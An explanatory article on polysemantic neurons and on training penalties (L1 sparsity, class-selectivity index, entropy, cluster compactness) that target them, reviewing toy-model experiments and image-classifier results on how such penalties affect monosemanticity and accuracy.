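# Penalties against polysemantic units in neural networks, and what they do to class clusters and accuracy

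## Polysemantic units and the ways activation can be spread out

A polysemantic unit is a neuron or filter in a neural network that responds to several unrelated features of the input, while a monosemantic unit responds to only one. Polysemantic units make a network hard to interpret, because a unit's output doesn't show which of its features was present. One way to deal with them is to add a term to the training objective that penalizes spread-out activation, so that each class of input ends up with its own units, cluster of activations or branch of the network. Most experiments of this kind use small models, and their results conflict on whether the extra term helps or hurts accuracy.

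### How a network trains, and where a penalty enters

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. Usually it then applies a function to the sum, most often ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation for that input. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a unit is a filter that slides one small set of weights over the whole image, producing a map of numbers, one per position. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, average that map to get one activation per image.

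Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a single number that measures its mistakes. For a classifier, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right class. The loss is 0.36 if that probability was 0.7, and 0.01 if it was 0.99. The gradient measures how fast the loss would change if each weight rose a little. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

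A regulariser, or penalty term, is an extra quantity in the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The penalty strength is written λ (α in some papers). At zero the network trains as usual, and as λ grows, training gives up more task performance to lower the penalty. *Regularization for Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, 2016) defines regularisation by its purpose, which is to reduce error on new data but not on the training data. Penalties against polysemantic units fit that definition only loosely, because their main purpose is to make the units easier to interpret. Experiments are needed to show whether they also reduce error on new data.

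Many regularisers act on the weights, but the ones that matter for polysemantic units mostly act on the activations. In *Chapter 7.10*, a set of notes on a deep-learning textbook, Ma (2025) explains that sparse weights mean few connections, while sparse activations mean few active units.

### A neuron for cats and cars

The standard example of a polysemantic unit is neuron 4e:55 in Inception v1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images that researchers generate to activate the neuron strongly show the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. As the introductory site AISafety.info explains, these images are evidence that the neuron does not track a sleekness that cats and cars share. If it did, the images should also contain snakes and ferrets, but they don't.

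Olah and colleagues call a unit polysemantic only when its triggers are unrelated. They call units with several related triggers multifaceted, such as the Inception v1 units that fire for dog heads facing left and for dog heads facing right, with a separate pathway for each. A person has to judge whether triggers are unrelated, and that judgement is most reliable with artificial data. If the input features are independent random variables that don't interact, a neuron that represents a combination of them is almost certainly polysemantic, as *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) notes. The judgement is less reliable with photographs and text, because a unit may track a real property that the person doesn't know about.

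Polysemantic units also make the connections between units harder to interpret. When each unit has only one meaning, a person can read an algorithm off the weights. For example, one car detector in Inception v1 draws on window detectors at the top of its field of view and wheel detectors at the bottom. But if two units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible links between features, and nobody can examine those links one at a time.

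Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could either "unfold" a finished network into pure features or train networks that never become polysemantic. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of mostly zero values, take the first approach, and penalties during training take the second.

### Superposition and the other causes

The best-known explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). In a layer, each unit is one dimension. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and when features outnumber dimensions, some of those directions have to overlap. Individual units then carry several features each.

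Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension, whose value is the first feature minus the second. A decoder that interprets a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second is wrong only when both features are on and cancel out. If each feature is independently on with probability p, this happens with probability p². For p = 0.05, that is one input in 400, and the decoder recovers about 95 per cent of the variance of each feature. Features can therefore share a dimension with little error only if they are rare.

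Something similar seems to happen in Inception v1. Olah and colleagues traced a clean car detector in one layer and found that the next layer spread its signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs don't appear in the same image, later layers can still tell them apart.

Superposition is only one of several causes, though. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features and two units, one unit for each feature, and rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. Each unit then responds to both features and looks polysemantic, even though the layer has enough units to represent each feature separately. The directions are still at right angles, no information is lost, and reversing the rotation restores the original units.

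Random starting weights can also cause one unit to represent several features even when there are units to spare, and in toy networks a sparsity penalty can preserve this mixing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists noise during training as another cause. Dropout, for example, switches off random units and so encourages redundant representations. In language models, some neurons may only appear polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that seem to activate a neuron for several concepts may share a word form. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" would look as if it represented both rivers and money.

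The same penalty could do little harm to one network and a lot to another, depending on why their units are polysemantic. If features are mixed across units because of a rotation or an accident of the starting weights, the network could in principle align its features with its units and lose nothing. If the layer holds more features than units, it can't, and making every unit monosemantic requires dropping features or widening the layer.

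### Three kinds of spread

A penalty needs a number with a gradient, which the definition of a polysemantic unit (one with several unrelated meanings) doesn't provide. Researchers therefore penalise some kind of spread in the activations and hope that this also removes polysemantic units. The activations can be arranged in a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Activation can spread along a row, so that many units are active for one input, or down a column, so that one unit is active for many classes. The rows that belong to one class can also differ widely from one another.

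The first two have counterparts in neuroscience. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* uses "population sparseness" for how responses to one odour are distributed across cells, and "lifetime sparseness" for how selectively one cell responds across many odours.

The usual penalty on spread along a row is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute activations for one input:

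L1 = |h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₙ|

The penalty is proportional to Σⱼ|hⱼ|, where hⱼ is the activation of unit j. The slope of this sum is 1 for every positive activation, so the penalty pushes all active units down equally. Units that contribute little to the task fall to zero, while units the task needs settle at slightly lower values. The network ends up with fewer active units per input. A penalty on the squares would push in proportion to the activation, so the push would fade near zero and many small values would survive. The penalty's strength is hard to set. In the small networks of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), too strong a penalty hurt performance on the task, and too weak a penalty left more polysemantic units.

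For spread down a column, the first step is to average a unit's activation over all inputs of each class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, then compute a class selectivity index, which they adapted from neuroscience:

SI = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the largest class average and r is the mean of the averages for all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to one class only scores 1. Leavitt and Morcos put this index into the loss. They average it over the units of each layer and then over the layers, multiply the result by α and subtract it. With a positive α, the gradient pushes each unit to respond more to its preferred class and less to the others. With a negative α it pushes the other way, towards units that respond to all classes alike.

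Entropy over classes measures the same kind of spread. Divide each class average by the sum of all of them, so that the averages become shares p₁ to p_K that add up to 1, and compute

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

The entropy H of a unit's activation across classes is 0 bits if one class has all of the activation and log₂ K bits if all K classes have equal shares. A penalty on H lowers the small shares and raises the large ones.

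The third kind of spread concerns a class as a whole. A class cluster is compact if the activation vectors of its inputs, the rows of the table, lie close to their common centre:

C = average of ‖h − c‖²

where h is the vector for one input and c is the mean vector of its class. The gradient pulls each vector straight towards its centre, and pulls harder the farther away it is. On its own this penalty has a cheap way out, since the network can shrink all its activations towards zero and the classes collapse onto each other. The silhouette coefficient is a score that covers separation as well. For each point it takes the mean distance a to its own cluster and the mean distance b to the nearest other cluster, and computes (b − a) / max(a, b). The score is close to 1 for points in tight clusters that lie far apart, and shrinking everything by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

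A network can do well on one kind of spread and badly on another. If one unit fires for every input and the others never fire, each row is as sparse as it can be without being empty, but the only active unit is not selective at all. If instead every unit fires only for cats, each unit has an index of 1, but every cat picture activates the whole layer. A class can also form a tight cluster in which all units are active.

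Over a batch of inputs, the L1 penalty is the sum of the whole activation table, whether added up by rows or by columns. Minimising it lowers total activation but doesn't determine how the rest is distributed across inputs and features. Sparse filtering, an older method for learning features, addresses this by rescaling both the features and the inputs before minimising the sum. According to *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016), this combination guarantees few active features per input, few inputs per feature, and roughly equal total activation for all features.

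### Two units, three scores

Take two units and three classes. Unit A responds mainly to the first class, and unit B responds equally to the first two.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation for classes 1, 2, 3 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.0 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Entropy over classes | 0.87 bits | 1.00 bits |
| L1 sum | 1.1 | 1.2 |

For unit B, the mean over the classes other than the preferred one is (0.6 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.3, so the index is 0.3 / 0.9. A is less spread out than B on all three measures, but by very different margins. B's selectivity index is less than half of A's, while its entropy is only about 15 per cent higher and its L1 sum 9 per cent higher. The L1 sum depends on the total amount of activation, not on how it is divided among classes, so doubling all of A's activations raises its sum to 2.2 but leaves its index and entropy unchanged.

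The penalties differ even more in how they change the units than in how they score them. If an L1 penalty takes 0.1 off every positive average, unit A becomes 0.8, 0, 0 and is perfectly selective. Unit B becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0, and its index and entropy don't change. An entropy penalty doesn't separate B's two classes at first either, because the gradient is zero for both at an exact tie, although the penalty would widen even a slight imbalance. A reward for the selectivity index separates them at once, because the calculation has to treat one of the tied classes as the preferred one, and the gradient then raises that class's average and lowers the other's. The task loss also affects these averages, and if the task requires B to respond to both classes, it may well keep the two averages where they are.

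Such measures can also diverge in real networks. Morcos and colleagues computed both the selectivity index and the mutual information between a unit's activation and the class. Mutual information can be high for a unit that is informative about several classes. In their image classifiers, batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, lowered the units' selectivity and raised their mutual information.

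### Why a class is not a feature

The selectivity index and the entropy use classes because labelled data sets come with them. But polysemanticity is about features, which can correspond poorly to classes.

In a network with five classes (car, bus, bicycle, cat and dog), a wheel detector might have a mean activation of 0.8 for the three vehicles and 0 for the animals. It has one meaning and a selectivity index of 0.33. Another unit, a bit like 4e:55, might have a mean activation of 0.8 for cars and cats and 0 for the rest. It has two unrelated meanings, but its index is higher, at 0.60. The wheel detector also has the higher entropy (1.58 bits against 1.00) and the higher L1 sum (2.4 against 1.6), so all three measures wrongly rank it as the more polysemantic unit. Restricting the wheel detector to a single class would also improve each score more than restricting the car-and-cat unit to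 one.

Penalizing a unit for responding to wheels across several vehicle classes could harm the network, since it builds its car detector from parts like wheels. If each vehicle class needed its own wheel unit, the network would have to learn wheels separately for each class, using only that class's pictures. The index can also fail to detect a polysemantic unit. A unit that responded to two unrelated things would still get a perfect index of 1 if both appeared only in pictures of cats.

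How much this matters depends on the layer. In the output layer of a classifier, each unit stands for a class by design, which is why Leavitt and Morcos left that layer out of their penalty. Early layers detect edges and curves, which occur in nearly every class. Morcos and colleagues say a class can be seen as a very abstract feature, so their results might apply to features in general, but they didn't test that. They concede that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low selectivity index.

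Other measures start from the inputs that activate a unit most. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) take the 50 image patches that activate a unit most and convert them into vectors with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. They sort the vectors into two to five clusters. Their index multiplies the silhouette score of the clusters, a score for how well the clusters match the class labels, and a score for how much better the best text description fits each cluster than the next-best one. The silhouette score deserves some caution because Gupta and Kumar estimate what chance alone would produce from randomly rotated copies of the vectors. Rotation leaves all distances between the vectors unchanged, so the copies should score the same as the original.

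*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures polysemanticity without class labels. It splits a unit's example inputs into two clusters and gives the unit a higher polysemanticity score the more the clusters differ in direction. Wheels from cars and wheels from buses should then count as one thing if the model that turns images into vectors places them close together.

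## Sparsity penalties in toy networks

In toy experiments, researchers generate inputs from a known list of features, train a small network on them, and switch on one feature at a time to see which units respond. The simplest penalty to try is L1 on the hidden activations. It produced mostly monosemantic units in one set of experiments but helped to produce polysemantic ones in another.

### Recovering 512 features from 64 numbers

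For *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger generated data with 512 features. In their standard setting, each feature is active with probability 1/64, at a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so an input has eight active features on average. A fixed random matrix then maps the 512 values to 64 numbers, which are the network's only input. The design imitates language, which has more features than a model has input dimensions, and most of those features are rare.

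The network has one hidden layer, usually of 1,024 ReLU units. Each unit adds a constant, called its bias, to its weighted sum before the ReLU. In the main task, the feature decoder, the network must output the original 512 values, and the loss is the squared error. In a second task, it must output a different random projection of the same features. A third task starts from the difference between two feature vectors, and the network must output the absolute value of every entry, so it has to compute something new as well as recover the input.

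To score a unit, they switch on each feature alone at full strength and compute

r = (activation for the unit's strongest feature) / (sum of its positive activations over all features)

A unit that responds equally to two features scores 0.5. A unit that responds at 1.0 to one feature and at 0.1 to another scores 0.91 but still counts as polysemantic, because the cut-off is 0.999. Jermyn and colleagues call this cut-off arbitrary, but it lets them compare networks.

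They first trained without any penalty and varied only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The networks all reached the same loss on the decoder task but had very different numbers of monosemantic units. With the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit, five had two, and four had units that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. With low learning rates, many units fired for most of the features. So when features are sparse, a more monosemantic network need not have a higher loss. Training can reach several equally good solutions, and a penalty may only have to steer it towards one of them.

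### L1 against a negative starting bias

Jermyn and colleagues then tried the L1 penalty at a range of strengths and compared the results with their own method, which doesn't change the loss.

That method came from looking at the biases, which were moderately negative in the monosemantic units and positive in the most polysemantic ones. A negative bias sets a threshold that the unit's weighted sum must exceed before the unit turns on. Because 512 features share 64 input numbers, a detector for one feature also picks up faint signals from others, and the threshold removes most of them.

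They therefore started training with biases of about −1. No unit fires at that level, so the gradient is zero and the network cannot train. So they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until units began to fire, and switched the decay off for the second half of training. If the starting bias was negative enough, between 30 and 50 per cent of the units became monosemantic, or roughly 0.6 to 1 such unit per feature.

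The best L1 network had about as many monosemantic units as the network that started with negative biases, and its task loss was similar or slightly higher. L1 changes the loss and therefore which solution is best, while negative starting biases only change which of the existing solutions training finds. Both methods need tuning, L1 in its strength and the biases in their rate of decay. If the biases decay too fast, more polysemantic units survive, and if they decay too slowly, training takes very long. On the absolute-value task, negative starting biases were enough only with a high learning rate or a slow decay. Networks with more monosemantic units had a lower loss on that task.

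The comparison with L1 is weaker evidence than the rest of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. It covers only the decoder task, and the description of the runs is inconsistent. The L1 networks' average starting bias is zero in the text but −1 in the list of training settings. If the list is right, those networks had both a negative starting bias and an L1 penalty, so the result is little evidence of what L1 does alone. The experiments also can't show whether either method improves generalisation, because every batch used freshly generated inputs, which made the expected training and test losses identical.

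Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of polysemantic units. The group had 33 units in networks with 32 inputs, 65 in those with 64, and 130 in those with 128. Jermyn and colleagues worked out that these units together compute a nearly linear function that raises each output slightly in proportion to its feature, which brings the outputs closer to the best estimate under uncertainty. A penalty strong enough to remove these units would probably remove this useful correction too.

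### The price of extra units

Making the hidden layer wider also produced more monosemantic units. The loss fell as the layer grew to 512 units, one for each feature, and then levelled off. Widening the layer further mainly increased the number of monosemantic units.

The effect of the negative start on the loss also depended on the width. It made no visible difference with 16 to 128 units. The more monosemantic networks had slightly higher losses with 256, 384 and 512 units, and lower losses with more than 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that polysemantic units compensate for a network having too few units. They also claim that the decoder can become more monosemantic without increasing the loss, even when it has fewer units than features. That claim seems too strong, given the slightly higher losses at 256 and 384 units.

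Extra units require more computation. In the decoder, each hidden unit has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so going from 512 units to 1,024 raises the number of weights from about 295,000 to 590,000. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by leaving out connections at random, but the loss rose so much that fully connected networks did better for the same amount of computation.

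Width doesn't help much when too many features are active at once. The networks started to become more polysemantic at about 16 active features per input, and at about 128 they had almost no monosemantic units left. At that point an input has twice as many active features as dimensions, and the network can recover the features only approximately.

### How L1 can leave two features on one unit

In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) studied a network in which L1 helps create polysemantic units even though there are enough units for every feature to have its own. The network has n features and m ≥ n hidden units. Each input has exactly one feature on, and the network has to copy the input to its output. The same weights are used into and out of the hidden layer, there are no biases, and only the output has a ReLU, so hidden activations can be negative.

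Each feature i has a vector Wᵢ of m weights, one for each hidden unit. Since only one feature is on at a time, Wᵢ is also the vector of hidden activations when feature i is on, and the L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The network copies its input perfectly if every Wᵢ has Euclidean length 1 and no two of these vectors have a positive inner product (the sum of the products of their matching weights). Negative inner products cause no error, because the output ReLU turns them into zero.

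One perfect solution gives each feature its own unit. In another, a single unit has weight +1 for dogs and −1 for airplanes. The sign of the hidden activation then distinguishes the two, and the output ReLU changes the absent feature's −1 to 0.

Which solution the network reaches depends on how the weights grow. Leaving the other features aside for a moment, each weight w in Wᵢ changes at a rate proportional to

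(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) · w − λ · sign(w)

The first term comes from the task. It pushes the length of Wᵢ up to 1 and is larger for larger weights. The second comes from the L1 penalty and pulls every weight towards zero with the same force. A weight grows only if its size exceeds λ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²).

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the squared length is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As the small weights vanish, the squared length moves closer to 1. When it reaches 0.95, the threshold is 0.2, and weights between 0.1 and 0.2 that were growing start to shrink. In the end one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the random start.

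Suppose dogs and airplanes both start with their largest weight on the same unit. If the two weights have the same sign, the inner product becomes positive and the network confuses the two features. The task loss then pushes both weights down until at least one reaches zero, and that feature has to move to another unit. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU sets the negative interference to zero, so nothing pushes the features apart and both stay on the unit.

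L1 doesn't separate the two solutions either. Whether the features share a unit or have one each, every input activates a single unit at a strength of about 1. The task error and the penalty are the same in both cases, so the gradient doesn't favour either solution. In the shared case, every row of the activation table is as sparse as possible, but one column still serves two features. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) raises the same problem for sparse autoencoders, where L1 doesn't directly penalise a unit for responding to several features.

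### Counting the collisions

The expected number of such accidents follows from simple probability. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. The chance that both members of a pair start with their largest weight on the same unit is 1/m, and the chance that those weights have opposite signs is one half. The expected number of polysemantic units is therefore

n(n − 1) / 4m, or about n² / 4m

For 256 features this gives:

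| Hidden units (m) | Pairs that start on the same unit | Pairs that stay there |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 127.5 | 63.8 |
| 1,024 | 31.9 | 15.9 |
| 4,096 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 65,536 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

About a quarter of the units end up polysemantic when a network has as many units as features. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units, and their counts matched the formula fairly closely. The last row is outside the range they tested.

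The penalty strength λ doesn't appear in the formula. According to the analysis, the weights take time proportional to 1/λ to become sparse, so a stronger L1 penalty should mostly bring the network to a similar result sooner. (If λ is too large, it drives all the weights to zero at the start.) Adding units helps, but slowly, because the number of units has to approach the square of the number of features before accidental polysemanticity becomes rare.

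*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a result about sparse autoencoders that involves the same square. If there are at least n² units for n features, then with high probability every feature has a separate unit that starts out aligned with it and with no other feature. For the 512 features of the decoder task, that would be 262,144 units. This many units are enough to get that initial alignment, but training may well succeed with fewer.

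*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests correcting these accidents during training instead of widening the layer, since they depend on the starting weights. One could copy a polysemantic unit, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. The copies might then drift apart and come to represent one feature each. Lecomte and colleagues hoped this would work but didn't test it.

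### Features that appear together

One commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on never showing the network two features at once. If dogs and airplanes appeared together, their activations of +1 and −1 would cancel and the network would miss both. The commenter predicted that with enough such inputs the number of polysemantic units would fall a lot, perhaps to zero. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely occur together. They hadn't measured how the number of polysemantic units changes with how often features occur together.

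The commenter also asked why L1 was necessary. The reply was that without it, every unit would have some weight for every feature, and one could rotate the whole hidden layer without changing the loss, so it would make little sense to ask what a single unit represents. This considerably weakens the charge against L1, because the penalty turns a layer in which every unit is mixed into one in which most units represent one feature and some represent two. The remaining mixed units are better described as mixing that L1 failed to remove than as damage it caused.

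The objection may also explain why L1 did better in the decoder experiments. Inputs there have eight active features on average, so two features that share a unit will sometimes interfere. The hidden units also have a ReLU, so a unit can't use +1 for one feature and −1 for another. Neither group varied these two conditions separately, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Co-occurrence can also have the opposite effect. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues from theory that polysemantic units in sparse autoencoders arise because features are often on together, whether or not they are positively correlated. The L1 sum could be one reason. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are both on at strength 1. Two separate units need an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. One unit whose output points halfway between the two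 directions needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. If the features nearly always occur together, merging them lowers the L1 sum.

### When sharing lowers the loss

In the collision experiments sharing was an accident that the network could have avoided for free. When features outnumber units, it can be the better solution. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues treat a layer's dimensions as a budget and ask how training divides it among features. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

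Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, a full dimension. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions have 1/2 each, and three that are evenly spaced in a plane have 2/3 each. The total can't exceed the number of dimensions.

When the loss is at its minimum, moving capacity from one feature to another cannot lower it. If capacity has diminishing returns, so that the first half of a dimension helps a feature more than the second half does, two features of similar importance should share a dimension. If it has increasing returns, one feature should get the whole dimension and the other nothing.

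Scherlis and colleagues work this out for a network whose units square their weighted sums. The target is Σ vᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ its importance. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

L = (κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum measures how badly the network represents each feature, and the second measures the interference between features. The kurtosis κ is the average of xᵢ⁴. It is high for sparse features, because a feature that is rarely on must take large values to have a variance of 1.

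With two features of importance 1 and a single unit, the loss depends on the features' kurtosis, κ. If the unit represents only one feature, there is no interference and the loss is κ − 1. If both share the unit with the best weights, the loss is 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Sharing is therefore better exactly when κ is above 3, the threshold that Scherlis and colleagues derive for the general case. Features that are on a fifth of the time, with values spread evenly around zero, have a kurtosis of 9, so the loss is 3.2 with sharing and 8 with a dedicated unit. If the same features are always on, κ is 1.8, and the loss is 1.14 with sharing and 0.8 with a dedicated unit.

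This predicts that the loss will rise under any penalty that forbids sharing among sparse features in a layer that is too narrow. In the example, the network would have to drop one feature, and the loss would rise from 3.2 to 8. When features differ in importance, the best solution gives each of the most important ones a full dimension, ignores the least important, and lets those in between share. Under the penalty, some features in this middle group would each get a unit, and the network would lose the others. Scherlis and colleagues didn't train networks with such a penalty, but they did check small networks with ReLU and with GeLU, a smoother version of ReLU, and found the same general pattern of sharing.

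Different bottlenecks explain why their conclusion about sparsity seems to contradict the decoder results, where sparse features gave monosemantic units and dense features gave polysemantic ones. In the capacity model, units are scarce, and sparsity lets features share them with little added error. The decoder usually has twice as many units as features, and its bottleneck is the 64 input numbers. Sparsity makes it possible to pick individual features out of those numbers, and the spare units allow each feature to have its own unit.

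The more monosemantic decoders had slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 units, which fits the capacity account reasonably well. The account fits less well with the lack of a difference at 16 to 128 units, where capacity is scarcest.

### What depends on the artificial data

All of these numbers come from synthetic inputs, and some of the results depend heavily on them. The equal losses in the decoder experiments come from tasks built around the features. One unit per feature is a natural solution when the network has to output every feature separately, but outputting only "car" does not require a classifier to keep its features apart. The estimate of n²/4m assumes one feature per input and hidden activations that can be negative. Shi and colleagues stress that the kurtosis threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic model with independent features, and that capacity describes only the geometry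 of the directions, not how accurately a network can recover the features.

The explanation for the collisions may apply more widely than the formula. L1 on activations is uncommon in ordinary training, but other things can also make a single unit come to represent a feature. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) identify noise in the hidden layer as a second cause. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* reports a more favourable effect of noise, using photographs. Training on noisy images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, acted like adding three terms to the loss and led to units that fire rarely and specialise. Specialised units can still be polysemantic, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

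As Shi and colleagues point out, it's hard to tell from a list of everything a unit in a real network responds to whether features share the unit by accident or because the layer is too narrow. Showing that the layer is too narrow takes evidence that it holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions. Lecomte and colleagues end their 2024 paper by calling for measurements of how much making units less polysemantic reduces performance in networks trained on practical tasks.

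## Rewarding and penalising class selectivity in image classifiers

Photographs come with class labels but no list of their features, so researchers can't switch the features on one at a time as they can in a toy network. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos instead used the labels to control how strongly the units of an image classifier prefer single classes. Accuracy fell when they strengthened that preference, and in some networks it rose when they weakened it. If the same holds for features, making a real network monosemantic will reduce its accuracy.

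### Adding the index to the loss

With μ for the mean selectivity index, the full loss is

loss = cross-entropy − α · μ

μ = (1/L) Σₗ (1/Uₗ) Σᵤ SIᵤ

Here L is the number of hidden layers, Uₗ is the number of units in layer l, and SIᵤ is the selectivity index of unit u. A tiny constant in the index's denominator prevents division by zero when a unit never fires. The formula averages over the units within each layer first, then across layers, because deeper layers have more units and would dominate a single average over all units. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it.

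Leavitt and Morcos computed the index separately on each random training batch. Their batches held 4,096 images from 200 classes in one set-up and 256 images from ten classes in another, or roughly 20 and 26 images per class, respectively. Class averages over so few images are noisy, which probably inflates the index a little, since the largest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. For the results, they recomputed the index on the whole test set.

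The main network was ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. It was trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel images with 200 classes and 500 training images per class. Two other networks were trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes: ResNet20, and a version of VGG16, an older design without skip connections. The strength α ranged from −100 to 100, and each setting had 20 networks, each trained from a different random start. The version published in 2021 adds the larger ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, with five networks per setting.

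### The accuracy curve

For ResNet18, the results at different strengths were as follows.

| α | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| below −3.5 | below 0.10 | increasingly worse than without the term |
| −3.0 | 0.12 | no significant difference from α = 0 |
| −1.0 | 0.22 | 53.60% (the maximum) |
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| 0.1 | above 0.35 | significantly lower than at α = 0 |
| 2.0 | higher still | about 6 points lower than at α = −2.0 |
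| 5.0 | higher still | about 25% |

Every penalty from α = −0.1 to α = −2.5 significantly improved accuracy, while even the smallest reward tested lowered it. The opposite effects of α = 0.1 and α = −0.1 show that the harm doesn't come merely from adding a term to the loss.

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all four networks, and ResNet20 had lost 5 points by α = 0.7. The effect of penalising selectivity varied by network. ResNet50 gained more than 1 point. ResNet20 gained nothing, but its mean selectivity could fall from 0.22 by a factor of about 2.5 before accuracy changed, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 points. VGG16 lost accuracy at every penalty strength, but only slightly. It lost half a point when selectivity was reduced fivefold and about one point when it was reduced tenfold.

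The evidence that increasing selectivity does harm is therefore broader than the evidence that reducing it helps. Both networks that benefited were trained on Tiny ImageNet, with only 450 images per class after Leavitt and Morcos set some aside for validation. With so few images, many mild regularisers might help. Leavitt and Morcos trained every network with the same small penalty on large weights and didn't compare it with a stronger one, so it's hard to say whether the 2-point gain comes from lower selectivity in particular.

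### Training with the penalty instead of deleting units

Earlier experiments mostly tested how important selective units are by deleting them (setting their activation to zero in a trained network) and measuring how far accuracy fell. Morcos and colleagues did this in 2018 and found that networks with more selective units generalised no better, and sometimes worse. Later deletion experiments gave mixed results, as Leavitt and Morcos recount. One group confirmed the finding for single units but, after deleting many units together, found signs that selectivity helps. Another found that deleting a selective unit lowers accuracy on some classes and raises it on others, so overall accuracy hardly changes.

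Deleting a unit can lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate its importance. If five units carry the same information about cats, removing any one of them does little damage, even if removing all five would do a lot. If accuracy does fall, it may be because the other weights were trained alongside the deleted unit. A network trained without such a unit might have reached the same accuracy in another way.

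A penalty during training avoids this problem because the network can adapt to low selectivity from the start. If it then reaches the same accuracy, selective units weren't necessary. The penalty also changes selectivity more directly than batch normalisation or dropout, which alter many other things in the network. But α has side effects too. For example, a strong reward for selectivity could damage a network by killing its units, so the claim that selectivity itself causes a change in accuracy depends on ruling out such explanations.

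### Where selectivity could hide

The penalty applies to individual units, so a network could in principle reduce it without losing any class information. It could rotate its activations until no single unit was selective for a class, while combinations of units remained as selective as before.

Leavitt and Morcos checked in two ways whether the penalty had only rotated the activations. The first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of activations while ignoring rotations and other reversible linear changes, so the distance between a layer and a rotated copy of it is zero. Because networks also differ through their random starts, Leavitt and Morcos used as a baseline the distances between the 190 pairs of networks that can be formed from the 20 trained with the same penalty. They then measured the 400 distances between penalised and unpenalised networks. In ResNet18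 these were larger than the baseline for every strength except −0.1, and the gap widened as the penalty grew, which rotation alone can't explain. However, if penalised networks are more alike than ordinary ones, their distances to ordinary networks will exceed this baseline in any case.

The second check is more convincing because it looks for the hidden selectivity itself. For each layer, it searches for the set of linear combinations of units with the highest mean selectivity. The combinations must be at right angles to one another, because otherwise all of them would settle on the single most selective direction. The maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single ones. It always stayed above the selectivity of the units themselves, as one would expect of a maximum. In the last two convolutional layers it barely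 changed, because those layers sit just before the output, which has to separate the classes.

Raising a unit's bias is a simpler way to lower the index than rotation. Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else, which gives an index of 0.80. If a higher bias adds 1 to both means, they become 1.9 and 1.1, and the index drops to 0.27. The difference between cats and the rest is still 0.8, and the next layer can subtract the constant.

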